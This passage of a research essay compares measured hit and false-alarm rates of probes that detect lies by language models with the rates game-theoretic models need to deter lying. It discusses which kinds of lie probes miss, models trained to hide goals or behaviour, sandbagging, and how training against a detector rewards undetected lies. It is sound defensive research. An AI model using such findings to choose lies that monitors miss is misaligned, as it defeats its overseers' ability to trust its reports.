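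The missed lies were detectable. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a separate probe for each kind of lie on the activations at that point. On held-out examples of the same kind, these probes had AUROCs of 1.00, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.95, in the order of the table. The low hit rates therefore come at least partly from training on one kind of lie and testing on another.

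Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not solve this. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications gave the best AUROC for false claims about the model itself, while training on omissions worked best for both hazardous tests. A mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was never the best. These comparisons cover only the logistic probe. They also come without significance tests, so small differences may be noise, but a gap between 99% and 0% is unlikely to be noise.

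*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found similar variation on ten datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe had AUROCs from 0.374, on known facts from the MASK benchmark, to 0.984, on the test of the model's false claims about itself. Training a probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the lowest figure to 0.697. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over the datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but that choice used the test results.

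An operator could run several specialised probes and raise a flag when any of them fires. This is another form of pooling by the maximum, so it raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Four probes that each flag 1% of honest answers will together flag between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

Detection may also depend on a model's attitude to its own conduct. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes which detected a model with an internal conflict about its harmful behaviour almost entirely missed one trained to see the same behaviour as right.

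### When the sender can choose the lie

If hit rates vary this much, a sender who knows the rates will prefer the lies the probe misses. Suppose a car seller earns 4 from an honest description and nothing from a flagged lie. For each false claim, the fixed-payoff formula gives the hit rate needed to deter it.

| False claim | Payoff if believed | Hit rate | Hit rate needed | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
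| No accidents | 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Low mileage | 8 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| One previous owner | 7 | 15% | 43% | 5.95 |
| Worn tyres, when they are new | 3 | 5% | None | 2.85 |

The first three lies are useful, meaning that they earn the seller more than the truth if the buyer believes them. The seller can expect 5.95 from claiming one previous owner, compared with 4 from honesty, so this lie is worth telling. The average hit rate for the three lies hides this because, at 63%, it is above the 60% needed to deter even the most profitable lie. The probe is even worse at catching the lie about the tyres, but this doesn't matter because the seller gains nothing by telling it.

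Weighting the hit rates by how often sellers have told each lie can make the probe look even better. If 60% of past lies were about accidents, 30% about mileage and 10% about owners, the weighted average is 82.5%. Once sellers learn which lies the probe catches, they will all lie about owners and the weighted average will drop to 15%. Something similar can happen when developers train a model against a detector and reward the lies it misses.

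The condition for honesty is therefore that every lie j available to the sender satisfies

βⱼ ≥ (Uⱼ − T)/(Uⱼ − C)

where Uⱼ is the payoff if that lie is believed. If all useful lies pay the same, only the lowest hit rate matters. Otherwise a better-detected lie can be the more tempting one. With the same payoffs for honesty and a flagged lie, a lie worth 10 that the probe catches half the time has an expected payoff of 5 and beats honesty. A lie worth 6 with a hit rate of 40% has an expected payoff of 3.6 and doesn't.

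Economists have built models with a separate detection rate for each lie. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, start from the chance that a person of one type can pass as another. In their main application, a seller sets prices for different groups of buyers and checks which group a buyer belongs to. Groups that value the product similarly are harder to tell apart, and the seller must set prices so that no buyer gains by claiming to be in another group. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) gives the example of a GPS logger that checks where someone has been. The chance of detection depends on the distance between the true and reported locations.

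Ball and Kattwinkel also let the seller choose the test after hearing the claim. An operator could do the same with probes, running one on claims about the model itself and another on reports of completed work. This avoids the extra false alarms from running every probe on every answer. But the operator has to choose the probe based on what the model says, without knowing what kind of lie it might be telling. The operator can easily recognise an answer about a hazardous subject, but may not recognise one given under hidden pressure.

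### Average, weighted average or minimum

Which figure to use for q depends on how much the sender knows and can control.

| Figure | In the car example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average over useful lies | 63% | Each kind of lie is equally common, and the sender can't choose between them |
| Average weighted by frequency | 82.5% | The mix of lies is known and stays the same |
| Minimum over useful lies | 15% | The sender can choose the lie and knows or can learn the hit rates |

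A sender often can't freely choose which lie to tell. A model that has to hide the user's gender can't replace that lie with one about something else, so the relevant detection rate is the rate for that lie. A sender who can choose but knows nothing about the probe has no reason to prefer the lies the probe misses. Her decision depends on the detection rate she expects, which may differ from any measured rate.

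The minimum rate isn't always enough either, because some games also have an upper limit on detection. In *Lies and consequences* with a bias of 0.2, a single detection rate of 55% allows full truthfulness. If the probe instead catches false claims of 1/2 only 15% of the time, the condition q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b² fails for that claim, since 0.032 is less than 0.04. If it catches claims just under 0.4 as often as 95% of the time, some senders will make those claims in the hope of being flagged. In such a game, each claim's rate has to be checked against both the lower and upper limits.

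The lowest hit rate measured on a small test set is also likely to be too low. Suppose a probe catches 55% of each of four kinds of lie, and a researcher tests 20 lies of each kind. The lowest of the four measured rates will average about 44% by chance. Testing more lies of the worst-detected kind corrects this, but a kind of lie that nobody thought to test may still have a lower hit rate than any in the table.

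## Combining hits and false alarms into one parameter

Measuring the hit rate β and the false-alarm rate α for the same kind of lie and the same unit still leaves two numbers, while a game has a single detection probability, q. The three obvious candidates for q are β, which ignores false alarms; β − α, which statisticians call Youden's J; and (β − α)/(1 − α), which divides Youden's J by the share of honest statements the probe doesn't flag.

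| Probe | β | β − α | (β − α)/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.899 |
| β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.857 |

The first probe's false alarms are harmless in some games. In others they rule out full honesty, even though the probe's three figures are very close.

### The most that a probe can be worth

Take an error-free detector that catches a share q of lies, and spoil it by flagging each statement it has passed with probability α. The spoiled detector flags honest statements at rate α and lies at rate q + (1 − q)α. Setting the second rate equal to β gives

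q = (β − α)/(1 − α)

For the first probe, the detection probability is 0.89/0.99, or 0.899. A detector that catches 89.9% of lies and has no false alarms would match the probe if it also randomly flagged 1% of the statements it passes. It would then flag 90% of lies and 1% of honest statements.

Anyone with the error-free detector can reproduce the probe's results by adding random alarms, so the probe never gives more information than that detector. This makes (β − α)/(1 − α) an upper bound on the strength of the equivalent error-free detector. Using β as q overstates the probe whenever it has false alarms and misses some lies. The bound concerns information about a given set of statements. In a game, the sender also reacts to the detector, and better detection can leave the receiver worse off, as it did with the partly committed sender in Min and Ederer's model.

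There is no matching lower bound. An error-free detector never flags honest statements, and the only one that can be built by processing the probe's output catches no lies. Keeping a share k of the probe's flags still flags honest statements at rate kα, which is zero only when k is zero. Flagging statements the probe has passed would also flag some honest ones. A judge who must never punish an honest person has no use for a probe with β = 0.99 and α = 0.001, but could use an error-free detector that catches 1% of lies. As a result, no single q is equivalent to the probe for every receiver.

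### An equivalent q for one receiver

For a receiver with a simple decision, we can calculate the equivalent q. Suppose he accepts or rejects each statement, and the share of lies is π. Accepting a lie costs him L and rejecting an honest statement costs him H. Let K be the cost of rejecting every honest statement divided by the cost of accepting every lie:

K = (1 − π)H / (πL)

If he rejects exactly the flagged statements, his loss is (1 − β) + αK times the cost of accepting every lie. With an error-free detector it is 1 − q times that cost. The two are equal when

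q = β − αK

| K | Equivalent q, α = 0.01 | Equivalent q, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest K at which the probe is useful | 0.899 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 1, a receiver without a detector would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting everything, and the equivalent q is β − α. The upper bound applies at K = (1 − β)/(1 − α), where the receiver is so suspicious that even with the probe he is barely willing to accept any statement. A receiver who believes statements by default has a K above 1, so even β − α is too high for him.

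If 1% of statements are lies and accepting a lie is ten times as bad as rejecting a truth, K is 9.9. The first probe is then as useful as an error-free detector with q = 0.80, and the second is useless. If the two mistakes are equally bad, K is 99 and neither probe is useful.

### What a flag proves

In the basic models, a flag proves that the statement is false, but these probes also flag honest statements. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are lies. The first probe flags 90 of the lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest statements, so the probability that a flagged statement is a lie is 90/189, or about 48%. The second probe flags the same 90 lies and 2,970 honest statements, so the probability is 2.9%.

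By Bayes's rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by β/α. That factor is 90 for the first probe and 3 for the second.

| Share of lies | Flagged statement is a lie, α = 0.01 | Flagged statement is a lie, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 48% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |

These figures must be calculated from the false-alarm rate that the threshold produces in use. If a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produces 3% on new data, the 48% falls to 23%.

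False alarms barely affect what the receiver learns from an unflagged statement. With the first probe, about 0.10% of unflagged statements are lies, almost exactly the same share as with a detector that has the same hit rate and no false alarms.

As lies become rarer, the receiver thinks a flagged claim is less likely to be false, so he responds less to the flag. With the quadratic loss used in *Lies and consequences*, a receiver who gives a flagged claim a 48% chance of being false moves 48% of the way from the claim to the state he would expect if the claim were a lie.

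### Why full honesty fails

The fully truthful equilibrium in *Lies and consequences* relies on the threat of an extreme reaction to a flag that honest statements never trigger. The following derivation, which is not one of the paper's propositions, adds false alarms to the same game.

1. Suppose that every sender reports the truth and the receiver knows this.
2. The probe still flags a share α of the reports. Flags now occur in equilibrium, so Bayes's rule determines what the receiver believes after one.
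3. Every flag is a false alarm. The receiver therefore believes a flagged claim and takes the action that matches it, as he does after an unflagged claim.
4. A sender in state x can claim x + b, where b is her bias, and get exactly the action she wants, flagged or not. (If x + b is above 1, she claims 1 and still gains.) Her loss falls from b² to zero, so she lies.

This argument doesn't depend on the hit rate, and it holds for any α above zero. For a bias of 0.1, a detector with no false alarms could support full honesty by catching about 4% of lies, but a probe that catches every lie and raises one false alarm per million honest statements could not. Vague messages, which removed the upper limit on q, don't help either, because the sender names the range that an honest sender in state x + b would have named, and the receiver believes it.

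Game theorists have studied this problem in other settings. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that when a player gains by moving first and letting the other player see the move, the advantage disappears if the second player observes it with even slight noise. *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2006) models jurors who reason by Bayes's rule from imperfect evidence. When crime is very rare, these jurors find it hard to convict anyone, so no punishment, however large, deters all crime.

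Suppose a juror convicts only when he is 95% sure that a statement is a lie, and his only evidence is a probe's flag. The first probe's flag is enough only if at least 17% of statements are lies, compared with at least 86% for the second probe.

### A receiver who binds himself to act on flags

Honesty can return if the receiver commits in advance to a reaction, for example by letting software make the decision. Take a bias of 0.1 and the first probe, and suppose that he answers flagged claims below 1/2 with action 1 and all other flagged claims with action 0. An honest sender now suffers from false alarms. She does worst in state 1, where her expected loss is

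0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1.1² = 0.022

Every lie has an expected loss of at least β(1 − β)/4, or 0.0225, by the earlier formula, so telling the truth is the best choice in every state, though by a small margin.

The receiver must then take an extreme action after 1% of statements that he knows to be true. If all states are equally likely, his average loss is about 0.006, compared with about 0.031 in the most informative equilibrium without a detector, where the sender says only whether the state is above 0.3. The commitment is therefore worthwhile, but he will want to break it whenever the detector flags a statement.

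The second probe has too many false alarms for this reaction. A sender in state 1 would expect to lose 0.37 if she were honest, but she would lose only 0.045 if she claimed just under 1/2 in the hope of a flag.

Avenhaus (2004) reaches a similar conclusion about arms control in *Applications of Inspection Games*. An inspector decides whether to check that a state is keeping to a treaty, and false alarms harm both. If the state were certain to comply, checking would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop checking and the state would cheat. But if he always checks and credibly announces his false-alarm rate beforehand, there is an equilibrium in which the state complies. He chooses the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating.

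### Equilibria with some lying

Without such a commitment, Avenhaus's game has an equilibrium with occasional violations, provided that the state would be deterred if it were sure to be inspected. The state cheats just often enough to make inspection worthwhile. In the notation used here, the odds of a violation are α/β times the ratio of the inspector's loss from a false alarm to his gain from detecting a violation. When the loss and gain are equal, the state cheats 1.1% of the time against a detector with the first probe's error rates and 25% of the time against one with the second's.

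The share of violations goes to zero as false alarms become rare, so a small α can still leave behaviour close to full compliance. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, prove something similar about Bagwell's game. Bagwell's result depends on players never randomising. If they can randomise and the noise is small, some equilibrium is always close to the one with perfect observation. The failure of exact honesty at one false alarm in a million is therefore less worrying, although neither result is about a sender who reports a state from a continuous range.

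Real receivers may also depart from Bayes's rule. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, describes a worker whose agreed effort produces a low output with probability 0.0001. Under the standard definition of equilibrium, an employer who sees that output must remain certain that the worker made the agreed effort. Kim finds this unreasonable and proposes that Bayes's rule should apply only when a signal's probability under the expected behaviour is above some small ε. Such a receiver could treat a flag as evidence of lying if α is at most ε, which is plausible for a false-alarm rate of 1% but hardly for one of 30%. False alarms would still harm honest senders, as they do with a committed receiver.

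Some experimental evidence supports doubting the standard prediction. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. But the test was about observing a first move, and people may react differently to a lie detector's flag.

### Penalties that follow automatically

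An outside penalty can deter lying even if the receiver ignores the flag. Suppose that each flag costs the sender ε in the *Lies and consequences* game, whether or not her statement was true. If everyone is honest, the receiver believes every claim. Telling the truth then costs the sender b² + αε on average, while the best lie costs βε. The truth is at least as good if

β − α ≥ b²/ε

At a bias of 0.1, the penalty must be at least 0.011 with the first probe and 0.017 with the second. A detector with a 90% hit rate and no false alarms needs no penalty at this bias, because the receiver's reaction alone deters lying.

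The penalty has to be automatic, because a person who reasons like Friedman and Wickelgren's jurors will refuse to impose it once lies become rare. A training process that subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every flag will impose it however rare lies become.

### False alarms in Min and Ederer's game

Min and Ederer add false alarms to their two-state model. Flags remain informative in this game because the committed sender lies often. With this extension, the sender does strictly worse than with no detector whenever the false-alarm rate is above zero but below the hit rate. For any hit rate below the threshold (t − μ)/(t(1 − μ)), a low enough false-alarm rate leaves the receiver exactly as well off as with no detector.

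Suppose the earlier example, with μ = 1/3, t = 1/2 and a threshold of 0.5, has a detector with β = 0.25 and α = 0.01. Of 600 cases, 200 are in state 1. The sender truthfully claims 1 in all of these, and the detector leaves 198 of the claims unflagged. The receiver acts on an unflagged 1 only if at least half of such messages are true, so the sender can get at most 198 lies past the detector, which she does by telling 264. The receiver acts correctly in 198 cases of state 1 and 202 of state 0, or 400 in total, the same as without a detector. The sender gets her preferred action 396 times, down from 400.

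Even within this one game, we can't replace the two rates with the single q of an error-free detector and still give both players the right payoffs. With any q up to 0.5, the sender gets her way 400 times, and with a higher q, the receiver is right more than 400 times.

The result holds only when the false-alarm rate is low, below about 8.9% in this example. Above that, the sender does better by always claiming 0 in state 1. At 9%, the receiver is right about 435 times, so a slightly worse detector helps the receiver by changing the sender's plan.

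A much higher hit rate can be just as useless to the receiver when state 1 is rare. If state 1 occurs in only 5% of cases, the threshold rises to 0.947, and the first probe, which catches 90% of lies, leaves him no better off than he would be without a probe.

### A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) includes both error rates from the start. Its game has two states, two messages and two actions, and the sender does not commit to a strategy in advance. The receiver wants his action to match the state, and the sender always wants it not to. The choice of message does not directly affect the sender's payoff, and the two possible lies have the same hit rate. The game has no equilibrium in which the message alone reveals the state.

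Suppose first that the receiver believes unflagged messages and assumes the opposite of flagged ones. A lie misleads him when the detector misses it, with probability 1 − β. The truth misleads him when the detector wrongly flags it, with probability α. The sender therefore prefers lying if 1 − β is greater than α, or in other words if

β < 1 − α

The receiver adjusts to this, but the dividing line is still β = 1 − α. Pawlick and colleagues prove that at most half of messages are truthful when the detector's β is below 1 − α, and at least half are when it is above. The proof assumes that mistakes in the two states are equally bad for the receiver, and it covers only prior probabilities at which the game has a unique equilibrium.

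At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe has to catch 99% of lies to reach the dividing line. The first probe catches 90%, which is well short of it. The second probe is above the line because it also catches 90% but needs only 70% at its higher false-alarm rate. Pawlick and colleagues use the second probe's error rates in their case study of decoy computers in a network.

When neither state is too rare, the share of messages that are truthful depends on whether β is below or above 1 − α. If β is below 1 − α, the receiver must be indifferent after an unflagged message, so half of the unflagged messages are lies and the truthful share is (1 − β)/(2 − α − β). If β is above 1 − α, half of the flagged messages are lies instead, and the truthful share is β/(α + β).

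| β | α | β − α | Truthful messages | Receiver is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.985 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 99% | 99% |

Two detectors with the same β − α can produce very different amounts of lying. At 1% false alarms, raising the hit rate from 98.5% to 99.5% changes the sender from lying almost always to telling the truth almost always. The receiver learns almost as much from the liar, because he can reverse nearly everything she says. How often the sender tells the truth is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector informs the receiver. Numerical results in the paper suggest that, for a fixed β − α, he does best when the two error rates are equal (β = 1 − α).

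For the first probe, the 9% applies when the rarer state has a probability of at least 9.2%. Between 1.1% and 9.2%, every sender claims the rarer state, so even fewer messages are true. Below 1.1%, the receiver ignores the detector and there is more than one equilibrium.

The 99% requirement applies to senders who want to mislead in every state, but few do. A seller, for example, wants the buyer to think well of her goods whatever their quality, so she is content for him to be right about the good ones. The requirement therefore shouldn't serve as a general standard for probes.

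### The payoff rule with false alarms

When the consequences of a flag are fixed in advance, the fixed-payoff rule needs only one more payoff. Besides U for an uncaught lie, T for an unflagged truth and C for a caught lie, let W be the payoff of a truth that the probe wrongly flags. Honesty is at least as good as lying if

(1 − α)T + αW ≥ (1 − β)U + βC

which rearranges to

β ≥ [U − T + α(T − W)] / (U − C)

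Avenhaus uses the same condition for a state under inspection, with the payoff of undisturbed compliance set to zero. The new term, α(T − W), is an honest sender's expected loss from false alarms.

For the seller in the earlier examples (U = 10, T = 4, C = 0), the hit rate that makes honesty pay depends on what happens to honest sellers whose statements the probe flags:

| Effect of a flag | Condition for honesty | Hit rate needed, α = 0.01 | Hit rate needed, α = 0.3 |
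|---|---|---|---|
| A review clears honest sellers at no cost to them (W = T) | β ≥ (U − T)/(U − C) | 60% | 60% |
| Every flagged seller ends up with the same payoff (W = C) | (β − α)/(1 − α) ≥ (U − T)/(U − C) | 60.4% | 72% |
| Every flag costs the seller a fixed 10 (W = T − 10, C = U − 10) | β − α ≥ (U − T)/10 | 61% | 90% |

Each of the three candidates for q is exactly right for one response to a flag. The hit rate, β, is right if someone reviews every flag and clears the honest sellers. When 1% of statements are lies, this takes 189 reviews per 10,000 statements with the first probe and 3,060 with the second. If the buyer walks away after any flag, q is (β − α)/(1 − α). If the penalty is a fixed fine, q is β − α.

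False alarms can also hurt honest senders more than these cases assume. Suppose a wrongly flagged seller loses her reputation and ends up with −30, while a caught liar, who had no reputation to lose, still gets 0. The required hit rate is then 63% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 30% false-alarm rate it rises to 162%, which is impossible, so no probe with that many false alarms can make honesty the better choice.

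The rule also helps choose a threshold. The probe in the first table of invented results had three operating points: 40% hits with 0.2% false alarms, 70% with 1%, and 90% with 10%. If buyers walk away after any flag, (β − α)/(1 − α) is 0.40, 0.70 and 0.89 at these points, and deterring the seller requires at least 0.6, given her payoffs. The middle and loosest thresholds both meet this requirement, but the middle one has a tenth of the false alarms, so an operator who wants honest sellers and few false accusations should choose it.

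## Comparing reported probe results with the required rates

The upper bound on q, (β − α)/(1 − α), lets us compare a probe's operating point with the rates that the economic models require. Calculating it takes a hit rate (β), the false-alarm rate (α) at the same threshold, and a fair control set of honest answers. Few papers on deception probes report all three.

### Results on the MASK benchmark

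MASK is a good place to start because it establishes what a model believes before pressuring it to say something else. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate on MASK, using probes that read layer 50 of the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To test whether a handful of confirmed lies is enough to train a probe when honest examples are plentiful, they trained each probe once with equal numbers of lies and honest answers and once with 340 honest answers, and repeated this over ten random splits of the data.

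With one to ten lies, the extra honest answers raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.055 and their hit rate by 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 lies, the AUROC rose by only 0.007, but the hit rate rose by 4.1 points. The paper plots the hit rates and gives only these gains as numbers. A gain can't serve as q. It does imply a minimum, since a hit rate that rose by 3.4 points must be at least 3.4%, but that minimum is too low to settle any of the comparisons below.

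The best targeted probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* had an AUROC of 0.697 on MASK's known facts. If the ROC curve is concave, that probe catches between 2% and 40% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the normal formula gives 6%. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which implies that they catch at least 65% of lies at the same false-alarm rate if the curve is concave. An operator who has examples of the lies a model will tell can therefore expect a much higher q than one who has to guess what those lies will be.

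### Hit rates at a stated false-alarm rate

The results in this table, all from 2026, come with both error rates.

| Source | Model read | Kind of lie | Honest control | Unit | AUROC | Hits at false-alarm rate | Upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS* | A model with a hidden goal | Denying the goal | The same denial from a model without the goal | Answer | – | 94% at 3% | 94% |
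| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with a false claim, familiar topics | Correct replies on those topics | Reply | 0.974 | 86.5% at 1% | 86% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with a false claim, maths | Correct replies on maths | Reply | 0.861 | 5.0% at 1% | 4% |
| Cooney and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Lies in role-play | Everyday chat | Answer | 0.964 | 73.2% at 1% | 73% |
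| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Lies in role-play | Honest answers in the same scenarios | Answer | 0.706 | 7.8% at 1% | 7% |
| *AgentDecept* | GLM-4.7-Flash, reading Gemini's transcripts | False reports about a task | Neutral turns | Run for hits, turn for false alarms | 0.979 | 18.9% at 1%, 56.8% at 2% | None, as the units differ |

The second and third rows describe the same attention-pooling probe. Its bound falls from 86% to 4% when the topic changes to maths. The best probe on maths caught 20% of the sycophantic replies, which gives a bound of 19%. Bajwa and Poesio set a new threshold for each test set using its honest replies. An operator who kept the threshold from the familiar topics could see quite different error rates on maths.

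### Results without separate error rates

Cooney and colleagues report most of their results as balanced accuracy, which gives β − α but not the two rates separately. They tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new one, Did-You-Lie. After each answer, the model is asked whether it lied, and Did-You-Lie reads the activations at its yes-or-no reply.

| Test | β − α, Goldowsky-Dill probe | β − α, Did-You-Lie |
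|---|---|---|
| Models prompted to give false answers to trivia questions | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A model prompted to hide that it knows the user's gender | 0 | 0.70 |
| Models trained to hide a behaviour | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The figures for trivia and for trained models are medians over the same Qwen models. If the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, the upper bound on q is at most a ninth higher than β − α. On trained models, the bound therefore stays below 5% for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and at about 33% for Did-You-Lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Goldowsky-Dill probe doesn't work when a model hides its knowledge of the user's gender, whether a prompt or training causes the lie. Did-You-Lie does work when a prompt causes it, so they attribute its weaker results on the trained version to fine-tuning.

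Some of the low figures may be due to responses wrongly labeled as lies. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that these models believe the opposite of what they say. One model, trained to treat every user as male, did so in only 49% of new situations. If a model has no belief about the user's gender, it isn't lying when it denies having such a belief. Moustafa and colleagues tested gender denials from the same benchmark, so some of the denials their probe missed may not have been lies.

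Cooney and colleagues also had a model check the labels on answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. Its results contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest answers. If those results were all correct, a perfect detector would appear to have a hit rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, which would give an upper bound on q of 61%.

Most of these tests tell the model to lie or train it to, whereas the sender in an economic model lies because lying benefits it. Hollinsworth and colleagues separated deceptive answers that followed an added instruction from those given without one. Their detectors had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. These are paired AUCs, so the limits for an ordinary ROC curve apply only roughly. At a 1% false-positive rate, those limits suggest a hit rate on spontaneous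 deception between 2% and 45% for the best detector and between 1% and 7% for the worst.

An overall hit rate would hide weak detection of spontaneous lies. These made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model. A detector that caught every instructed lie but no spontaneous ones would still have a hit rate of 91% on the smaller model and 96% on the larger.

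Industry reports also describe poor transfer to new cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained whole language models as detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), but on unfamiliar lies these barely beat models that had only been prompted. According to Cooney and colleagues, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found that probes like Goldowsky-Dill's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Its probes showed promise, but problems with calibration and validation left the team unsure whether to trust them.

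### Three operating points in detail

Three rows of the table cover the range from strong to weak results: sycophancy on familiar topics (86.5%), role-play lies by the 70-billion-parameter model (73.2%) and role-play lies by the 8-billion-parameter model (7.8%).

In the sycophancy test, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply agrees or disagrees in one sentence. Each reply makes one claim, so the hit rate per reply is also the hit rate per lie. The probe flagged 300 of 347 sycophantic replies (95% confidence interval 82% to 90%). A 1% false-alarm rate allows at most three alarms in 347 honest replies, and with three alarms the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.5%. Combining the ends of the two ranges gives an upper bound on q of between 82% and 90%.

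Bajwa and Poesio warn that they didn't check whether this probe simply detects agreement, but its operating point largely rules this out. About 29% of the honest training replies agree with a professor who is right. If the test set has the same share, it contains about 100 such replies, and the threshold flags at most three honest replies of any kind. The probe would therefore flag at most about 3% of honest agreements, compared with 86.5% of sycophantic ones. Another weakness is that the replies come ready-made from a dataset. The probe reads Llama's activations as it processes a false sentence, and those may differ from its activations when it generates one itself.

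**Role-play, 70 billion parameters.** Cooney and colleagues set this threshold on everyday chat, so the 1% says little about honest answers from a character with a reason to lie. The AUROC helps here, because the lower limit on β for any ROC curve rearranges to

α ≤ (1 − AUROC)/(1 − β)

With an AUROC of 0.964 and a hit rate of 73.2%, α on honest role-play answers is at most 13%. If the ROC curve is concave, α is at most 6.7%, and if the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, it would be 2.7%. The upper bound on q is then between 69% and 73%.

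Whether false answers given in role-play are lies depends on the definition. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe it. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on the answers. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, which is the fairer control. Each probe also failed at least one test in which truth conflicted with something it usually accompanies, such as following instructions. A high hit rate on role-play may therefore come from a cue that is missing from other lies.

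**Role-play, 8 billion parameters.** This test has the better control because each of its 371 scenarios has both an honest and a deceptive answer. In one scenario, a student who has neglected an assignment either admits it or makes up a story about a grandmother's operation. The probe flagged 29 of the 371 deceptive answers, or 7.8%. A deceptive answer like the student's contains several false claims, so 7.8% is the chance of flagging the whole answer, not each claim in it. The upper bound on q is between 3% and 11% after allowing for sampling error in both rates.

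### Comparison with the required rates

If the upper bound on a probe's detection probability is below a required minimum, the probe doesn't meet that requirement. A bound above the minimum doesn't show that the probe meets it, because the actual detection probability may be lower than the bound.

| Requirement | Sycophancy, 82% to 90% | Role-play, 70B, 69% to 73% | Role-play, 8B, 3% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
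| Seller with payoffs 10, 4 and 0: at least 60% | Above | Above | Below |
| *Lies and consequences*, b = 0.1: 4.2% to 98.4% | Inside | Inside | Inside at 7%, but the range starts below the minimum |
| *Lies and consequences*, b = 0.2: 20% to 87.3% | Inside at 86%, but the range crosses the upper limit | Inside | Below |
| Min and Ederer, μ = 1/3: above 50% | Above | Above | Below |
| Min and Ederer, μ = 0.1: above 88.9% | Below at 86%, but the range reaches the threshold | Below | Below |

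The 8B role-play probe is far too weak to deter the seller, but it could deter a sender with a bias of 0.1 if the receiver responds to a flag with an extreme action. If the receiver never moves more than 0.3 from the claim, the minimum detection probability rises to 13%, which the probe does not reach.

The probe for hidden goals in *Telling FIBS* has a bound of 94%, which meets the required rate for the seller and for both of Min and Ederer's cases. But it exceeds the 87.3% limit for a bias of 0.2, so full honesty would fail at that bias even if every flag were correct. The 70B role-play probe catches fewer lies but stays within that limit.

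On maths, the sycophancy probe meets none of the required rates in the table. Its bound is 4.0%, slightly below the 4.2% needed at a bias of 0.1.

Above Min and Ederer's threshold, the receiver's share of correct decisions is 1/(2 − q) if t = 1/2 and flags are error-free. With μ = 1/3, he is right 67% of the time without a detector, 76% to 79% of the time when q is 69% to 73%, and 88% of the time when q is 86%.

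### The same results with false alarms

All these probes produce false alarms, so full honesty in *Lies and consequences* requires a receiver who commits in advance to how he will react. Suppose again that he responds to flagged claims below 1/2 with action 1 and to other flagged claims with action 0. We can then find the highest false-alarm rate at which all senders prefer the truth by comparing, in every state, the expected loss from telling the truth with the expected loss from the best lie.

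| Probe | Highest α, b = 0.1 | Highest α, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, β = 86.5% | 2.2% | None |
| Role-play, 70B, β = 73.2% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Role-play, 8B, β = 7.8% | 2.8% | None |

At a bias of 0.1, all three probes can work if α is 1% for honest senders under the same pressure. At 0.2, only the 70B role-play probe can. The 8B probe misses too many lies, and the sycophancy probe makes the receiver's reaction so predictable that some senders want to be flagged. With the same 86.5% hit rate and no false alarms, a detector would need the receiver to react differently, switching from action 1 to action 0 at a claim of 0.4. With 1% false alarms, that reaction also fails, because a sender in state 0.72 loses 0.043 by claiming 0.39 but 0.048 by telling the truth.

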